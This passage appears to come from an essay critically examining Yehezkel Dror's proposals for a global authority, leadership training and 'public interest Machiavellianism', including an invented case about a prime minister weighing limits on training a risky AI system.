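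Unlike Dror, Bostrom leaves open both whether the hypothesis is true and whether the remedies would be worth their dangers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that governments know which lines of research to avoid. He also fears that oppressive control would create more people who want civilization destroyed. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

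The Ye Wenjie effect is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of its size. Bostrom argued that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands. By the same reasoning, if the uncertainty is spread evenly over four factors of ten, doubling the number of such people would raise the risk by about 7.5 percentage points (doubling is 0.3 of a factor of ten, and 0.3 divided by 4 is 0.075). Surveillance that stopped most attacks could more than offset that increase. But if surveillance made such people ten times as numerous, the risk would rise by 25 points, and the case for surveillance would be much weaker.

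### Who guards the guards?

A body strong enough to disarm every state could also become a tyranny that no state could resist. Dror acknowledged that the new tasks required more powerful leaders, which increased the dangers of power, and he asked who will guard the guards. He replied that "innovative institution design" and better leaders could supply an answer. The council and the constitutional court are his main attempts to design such institutions.

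The constitutional court would be a weak check on the Authority because it would need someone else to carry out its rulings. In 2015 Dror wanted the weapons monopoly to cover "other means of large scale violence" too, so if the Authority ignored a ruling, nobody else would have the force to intervene. Bostrom similarly argues that if a harmful ideology captured any world government, the regime might never permit the experiments that could reveal something better. A 1 per cent yearly chance of capture would add up to almost 40 per cent over fifty years, roughly the two generations Dror had in mind. A captured Authority would also be unlikely to dissolve itself on schedule.

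Marien defends the book as "timely, sensible, pragmatic idealism". He finds Dror's scheme tame compared with the "Gaian World Order" of the activist Ross Jackson, which includes a new congress, bank and council of elders. He also criticizes Henry Kissinger's *World Order* for ignoring global governance and most of the new technologies. His only doubt is whether the frightening image of Leviathan helps. This is a fair defence of Dror's goals, many of which, such as protecting biodiversity and closing tax havens, are familiar progressive causes. But it does little to answer the fear of abuse, because an authority with good goals could still abuse unchecked power.

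Dror's Authority would begin undemocratically. He argued that China, India and Indonesia, which together have about 40 per cent of the world's people, would dominate a parliament elected by one person, one vote, and that the other powers would never accept it. But this argument rules out only a parliament with seats proportional to population. In the European Parliament, Malta has a seat for roughly every 90,000 people and Germany one for roughly every 870,000, so that large countries do not dominate small ones. A world assembly could use a similar rule, or could start with only the power to dismiss members of the Authority.

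Dror also wrote that only "duly selected" political leaders can legitimately make such choices. Being duly selected may entitle an American president to decide for Americans, but not for Nigerians. Dror hoped for broad popular support and, in the distant future, for a global body chosen by lot. Until then, he wrote, the Authority must not be hindered by the equality of states or by popular opposition. People who had no part in founding it would have to trust it with weapons that nobody else may own.

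### How self-interested states could found it

Dror's premises also make his proposed authority hard to establish. He claimed that states put their own interests first and break agreements when it suits them, so it is unclear why they would create a body that can overrule and disarm them. If they would create it willingly, they are more cooperative than he claimed, and the case for overwhelming force is weaker.

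Dror's answer is that a terrible enough catastrophe might change what states think their interests are. The best historical test of this idea came in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, when the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, with no veto over punishments. The Soviet Union would not accept inspection and control while the Americans still had the only bombs, and the plan failed. Bostrom points out that decades of shared fear of annihilation during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament.

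Dror's account of human nature adds to the doubt. He wrote that under pressure even civilized societies look for enemies to blame, and that crises tend to produce aggressive values. After an engineered pandemic, China and the United States might accuse each other of starting it. Waiting for a calamity is also a poor plan when the danger is extinction, because the first clear warning could be the extinction itself. Dror sensibly wanted people to prepare designs beforehand for when an opportunity came, but having designs ready doesn't give the major powers a reason to adopt them.

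Current relations between the United States and China are not encouraging. The EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, citing the Financial Times, describes a November 2026 agreement among nine governments to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. The United States is therefore organizing part of its AI policy against the country Dror expected to be its partner.

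China and the United States could still found a limited body out of self-interest. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar during the Cold War when they drafted the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. China and the United States might similarly act together to stop small states and private groups from making engineered viruses. But the founders of such a body would be least willing to restrain themselves, so it would be much less useful in an AI race between them than against Dror's murderous sect.

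A gradual path avoids some of this. In *Planet in Peril* (2022), the historian Michael Bess recommends that countries strengthen international institutions step by step. Dror's own book has a model for this, the French official Jean Monnet, whom he profiles as a prototype of a great leader. Monnet helped to found the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, when six countries put two industries under a joint High Authority. Turning that arrangement into the European Union took about forty years of further treaties. The founding came after a catastrophic war, as Dror would have predicted, but the members kept their armies and could judge how well the institutions worked before giving them more power.

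The same method could start with inspections of the largest AI data centres and of companies that make DNA to order, and extend to other dangers if the inspectors proved competent and honest. Forty years may be too long to wait for protection against engineered viruses or advanced AI. Bostrom notes that states can take decades to reach agreement, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. This is a strong reason to begin inspections before a calamity, but a much weaker reason to give the first inspectors an army.

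## The political leaders Dror asked for

Dror thought that even a well-designed world authority would fail under the politicians of his day. In the 2020 chapter that the Policy Studies Organization reprinted, he compared two imaginary worlds. In one, politicians wholly committed to preventing global catastrophes run the United Nations as it is now. In the other, ordinary politicians run a perfectly designed system of global government. He expected humanity to thrive in the first and face escalating catastrophes in the second.

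The comparison between leaders and institutions favours leaders partly because Dror assumes they will be good ones. Leaders could repair a bad institution or ruin a good one, but parties, elections and appointments decide whether committed or bad leaders reach office. His case therefore depends on whether anyone can produce committed leaders and reliably choose them.

### Why political leaders are decisive

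In *Priming Political Leaders for Fateful Choices*, Dror guessed that at most about ten thousand people significantly affect the future, among them scientists, entrepreneurs and artists as well as politicians. By 2020 he guessed that a hundred thousand people exercise about 80 per cent of the influence that human choice has on the future, and that a thousand of them account for about 60 per cent of that share. On those figures, an average member of those thousand has about 150 times as much influence as an average member of the other 99,000. He allowed that the guess might be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but even if the group were a hundred times larger, one person in 800 would still have most of the influence.

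Dror gave no method for these figures, and it is hard to think of one. It would require, for example, dividing the credit for a parliament's ban on a weapon among the minister, the campaigners and the millions who voted. But his argument needs only the weaker, plausible claim that a few people make the main decisions about dangerous technologies.

Dror singled out political leaders because only they can legitimately make laws, command large-scale force and set up a world authority. A scientist who invents a virus has no authority to forbid everyone else to make it, and neither does a campaigner who denounces it. By 2020 he held that being properly chosen was not enough, and that leaders who shape the lives of future generations must also be morally and cognitively qualified. He does not explain whether citizens would still have to obey a president who was properly elected but ignorant.

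He thought most leaders lacked the knowledge, morals and will for the task, and that current crises took up their attention. He based this on his experience as an adviser, citing a "strong impression" from contacts with senior politicians in many countries and recalling politicians who would not promise to attend a five-day workshop on science and technology. This is useful testimony from someone with rare access, but Dror did not compare politicians with executives or professors, who might do no better, and a busy minister can have good reasons for refusing a five-day course. He also partly blamed badly designed institutions and a "sleep-walking public".

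### A mirror for rulers

Dror called *For Rulers* a "Mirror for Rulers", after the "mirror for princes", a kind of book that shows a ruler what a good ruler is like. Erasmus wrote one in 1516 for the future emperor Charles V. Machiavelli's *The Prince*, written about 1513, used the same form to give much less pious advice.

The book's model leader is the Homo Sapiens Governor, a politician whose first loyalty is to the species. In it, Dror restates raison d'humanité, urges humankind to strengthen its collective ability to deliberate, and calls on political scientists to reconsider how countries select their leaders. Lum (2019), in *Book Review*, described it as "a thoughtful letter to future political leaders" on the virtues they need, and as a philosophical foundation for a new approach to leadership. Leaders would still need a way to develop those virtues.

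Dror used the phrase again in the 2020 chapter, in a short science fiction story. Beings from another planet secretly alter the minds of a thousand leaders, advisers and spiritual leaders to turn them into "superb Homo sapiens governors". A century later, humanity has neutralized its nuclear weapons, abandoned dangerous research and curtailed "some easily misused human rights". Dror conceded that a story proves nothing and used it to illustrate how much a few people can do. But the story leaves out the hardest step, because the aliens install the motives that a human school would have to teach.

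### Priming, reform and spiritual leaders

Dror's first step was priming, which he defined as making someone ready to do something. Advisers and scholars would show politicians plainly what new tasks they face and which qualities of mind those tasks require. The 2020 chapter proposes a Global Political Leadership Seminary for this purpose, with one-week workshops for senior politicians and three-month courses for students. Participants would practise fateful decisions in virtual reality games. Dror did not want to exhort anyone and did not expect conversions. He estimated that the seminary would cost about €20 million a year to run.

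He also wanted to change how countries choose and advise their leaders. Candidates would disclose their health, education, experience and wealth, and panels of citizens drawn by lot, like juries, would question them in public. Elections would be held every six years to reduce the pressure of campaigning, and money would no longer influence them. Universities would teach the subjects future leaders need, which Dror thought most political science departments neglected. Leaders would also have better professional staffs. Marien reports that the 2014 book recommends an inner circle of 10 to 15 advisers, with friends excluded and flatterers dismissed.

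Dror thought spiritual leaders might matter even more than politicians. Strict limits on technology would last only if many people accepted some pain now for the sake of later generations, and he looked to spiritual leaders to build a sense of common humanity and to help with tragic choices. He put the current number of such leaders at "near to zero", with only one person meeting even part of the requirements. He did not name the person, but the 2014 book gives Pope Francis as an example. He regretted having no promising ideas for finding more and left the matter mainly to luck, which Machiavelli called *fortuna*. This is a serious gap because his plan depends on the public support these leaders would help build.

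### The code of ethics

Dror's code of personal ethics for political leaders has 25 points in the 2014 book, and he published a revised selection in *Preventing Hell on Earth*. Under the code, leaders must treat politics as a calling and keep improving their own minds. They should admit their errors, learn from critics without hostility and choose advisers who argue back. They must also prepare successors, and leave office if their physicians and spiritual advisers judge that illness has impaired them.

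Dror's most demanding duties for leaders concern power. Leaders must consider public opinion on its merits but not be "enslaved" by it, and must risk their office, and even their lives, when the mission requires it. A leader who cannot carry out a critical part of the mission should resign.

Most of these duties depend on the leader's own conscience, which is a weak safeguard against some kinds of corruption. The UIA commentary on Dror's 1994 report describes an official who favours a company that rewards his family years later. Dror's demand that the whole family be above suspicion covers such a case in principle, but questioning candidates before an election cannot detect a payment made after they leave office. The code also makes it an "absolute duty" to get rid of evil politicians but does not say who decides which politicians are evil, so two determined leaders could each apply the rule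 to the other.

### Public interest Machiavellianism

Dror did not think leaders could win enough power to protect the species through honesty alone. His view, public interest Machiavellianism, is that they may use some manipulation to gain the power their mission needs, but not for personal ends. According to Marien, Dror found the chapter on it unpleasant to write. In that chapter he discusses 19 strategies, including camouflaging necessary but unpopular actions, seeming frank without being fully frank, and playing down a commitment to humanity when voters would dislike it. In another chapter, he considers hiding from the public how much of a gamble some decisions are.

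Under the 2015 code, leaders must limit such behaviour to the essential minimum and take care not to enjoy it. According to the 2014 book, they must also stay strictly within the law when raising money, and should give the public a true picture in a crisis, to limit panic.

The underlying argument is that public and personal morality can conflict. In a 1973 essay on "dirty hands", the philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a good candidate who can win only by promising school building contracts to a dishonest local boss. A private person should refuse such a deal, but if the candidate keeps his conscience clean by refusing, the people who needed a better government suffer. Dror's leader has the same problem with much larger stakes, since losing power might leave humanity unprotected.

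This argument can justify an occasional deception, but it leaves the leader to judge when deception is necessary. The limits are also hard to enforce, because nobody can check whether a politician secretly enjoys manipulating people. Dror's 22 historical prototypes of great leaders include Gandhi and Mandela, but also Hitler and Osama bin Laden. The attributes he found they shared, such as devotion to a mission, self-confidence and iron will, may distinguish effective leaders from weak ones, but good and murderous leaders both have them. A would-be tyrant could use the same 19 strategies and ignore the limits.

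### An unpopular limit on AI

In an invented case, a prime minister governs a country of 25 million people that is home to a leading AI company. Her advisers believe the company's next system has a serious chance of escaping human control. She is considering a law that would forbid training the system until independent testers are satisfied. The law would cost the economy €10 billion a year, or €400 per person. Sixty per cent of voters oppose it, and an election is a year away.

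Under Dror's code, she first has to examine the opposition on its merits. If voters object because one poor region would lose most of the jobs, she can compensate the region. If they think the danger is imaginary, she has to persuade them. Dror wrote in *Priming the Policy Strata for Fateful Choices* that senior politicians carry most of the responsibility for telling the public the truth, including unwelcome truths. If persuasion fails and she still believes the danger is grave, she should put the law to parliament and risk losing the election.

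If parliament rejects it, the code requires her to resign rather than cling to power. But if her successor would also abolish the government's small testing programme, her resignation would leave the country less safe. The rule makes more sense as a defence against leaders who persuade themselves they are indispensable. She should stay only if she can name something important she will still achieve.

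Under public interest Machiavellianism, she could take the easier course of passing the law quietly as a measure to save electricity, without ever mentioning the danger. Dror considers this kind of camouflage in his 2014 book. It might well work for a year, but the limit may have to last a decade. If the real purpose has a 10 per cent chance of coming out each year, it has a 65 per cent chance of coming out within ten years. If it did, voters would learn that they had each been paying €400 a year for a reason she had hidden, and they would have less cause to believe her next warning. Dror himself called public support essential because necessary measures are hard to carry out without it.

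Concealment would also remove her best chance of finding a mistake. Her advisers may have exaggerated the danger, and outside scientists cannot correct an argument she never makes in public.

Some secrecy avoids this problem. She could keep her negotiating position with the company private for a few months, or withhold technical details that would help criminals, and explain both decisions later. In *Perpetual Peace*, an essay Dror cites for other reasons, Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its principle could not be followed openly. A rule allowing temporary secrecy in negotiations passes this test, but one allowing leaders to disguise the purpose of laws fails it, because voters who knew of the rule would suspect every law.

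### Can such leaders be trained?

Dror held that many politicians could improve themselves if they had the will, and his code makes their qualities their own responsibility, "not that of your genes and environment". Yet he also wrote of rare "mutant" rulers with a genius for statecraft, who cannot be relied on to appear. He wanted the seminary to vet applicants for moral stature, intelligence and sincere concern about humanity, so it would not have to create these qualities itself.

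Dror's earlier Jerusalem Post article about Jewish leaders, *Train leaders to think differently*, suggests how to reconcile these views. He argued that training can give people new ways of thinking if they already have "high motivation and good brains". On this account, a school can teach politicians what gene editing is and how to reason about uncertain dangers, but it has to find people who already care about these questions.

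That is a sensible division of labour, but it only provides scientific knowledge, which Dror wrote that politicians could acquire without much difficulty. He was more worried about tribalism, enemy-seeking and the determination to stay in power. He wanted the seminary to teach how little people can be remade, using the history of the Soviet Union and the crisis of the Israeli kibbutz movement. If so, the moral quality of leaders would depend mostly on how they are selected.

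### Who selects the elite?

The UIA commentary objects that elites largely select themselves, by criteria that the existing elite has refined. It compares the result to the Soviet *nomenklatura*, the privileged officials who filled the important posts. The seminary is open to this objection because philanthropic foundations would pay for it, its own staff would presumably choose the students, and Dror hoped to attract them with a "snob appeal" admissions procedure. People who already thought like Dror would find it easiest to convince the staff of their sincere concern.

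The panels drawn by lot are his best answer, because they let people outside the elite question those who want to join it. He also proposed a second chamber of parliament, mainly of scholars, artists and thinkers, with a quarter of its members drawn by lot from all citizens, but the distinguished members would outvote the ordinary ones three to one. The UIA commentary recommends mutual challenge within elites and a public record of leaders' promises, so that voters can compare them with results. Such a record would cost little, and Dror could have adopted it without changing any of his plan except camouflage, which conflicts with it because a leader who hides the purpose of a law gives voters the wrong standard for judging it.

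Dror's *Steering Human Evolution* also proposes shared decision-making. Its eleventh thesis is that "political leaders 2.0 are the main answer", and its twelfth is that "pluralist decision teams transform governance". The 2020 chapter describes a possible three-person team that would replace a president or prime minister and include at least one woman and one non-politician. It also warns that leaders without worthy partners and advisers are dangerous.

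A team of this kind would protect a country against one badly chosen member. If each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of being unfit, the chance that at least two of the three are unfit is only 2.8 per cent. But if the same narrow elite chooses all three, their faults will tend to coincide, and the risk could be close to 10 per cent. The index of Dror's book also lists an "Assessor Senate", and the name suggests a body that judges leaders or their decisions. Whether it would answer the UIA's objection depends on who appoints the assessors, which is not clear from the index or the thesis titles.

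In 2015 Dror called his own proposals for improving leaders "inadequate", said the literature he had checked offered even less, and asked for small groups to work on better ideas in private. Five years later he wrote that most of his ideas were too far ahead of reality to be feasible until catastrophes taught people to accept them. He made an exception for the seminary, which he thought could open after at least two years of preparation.
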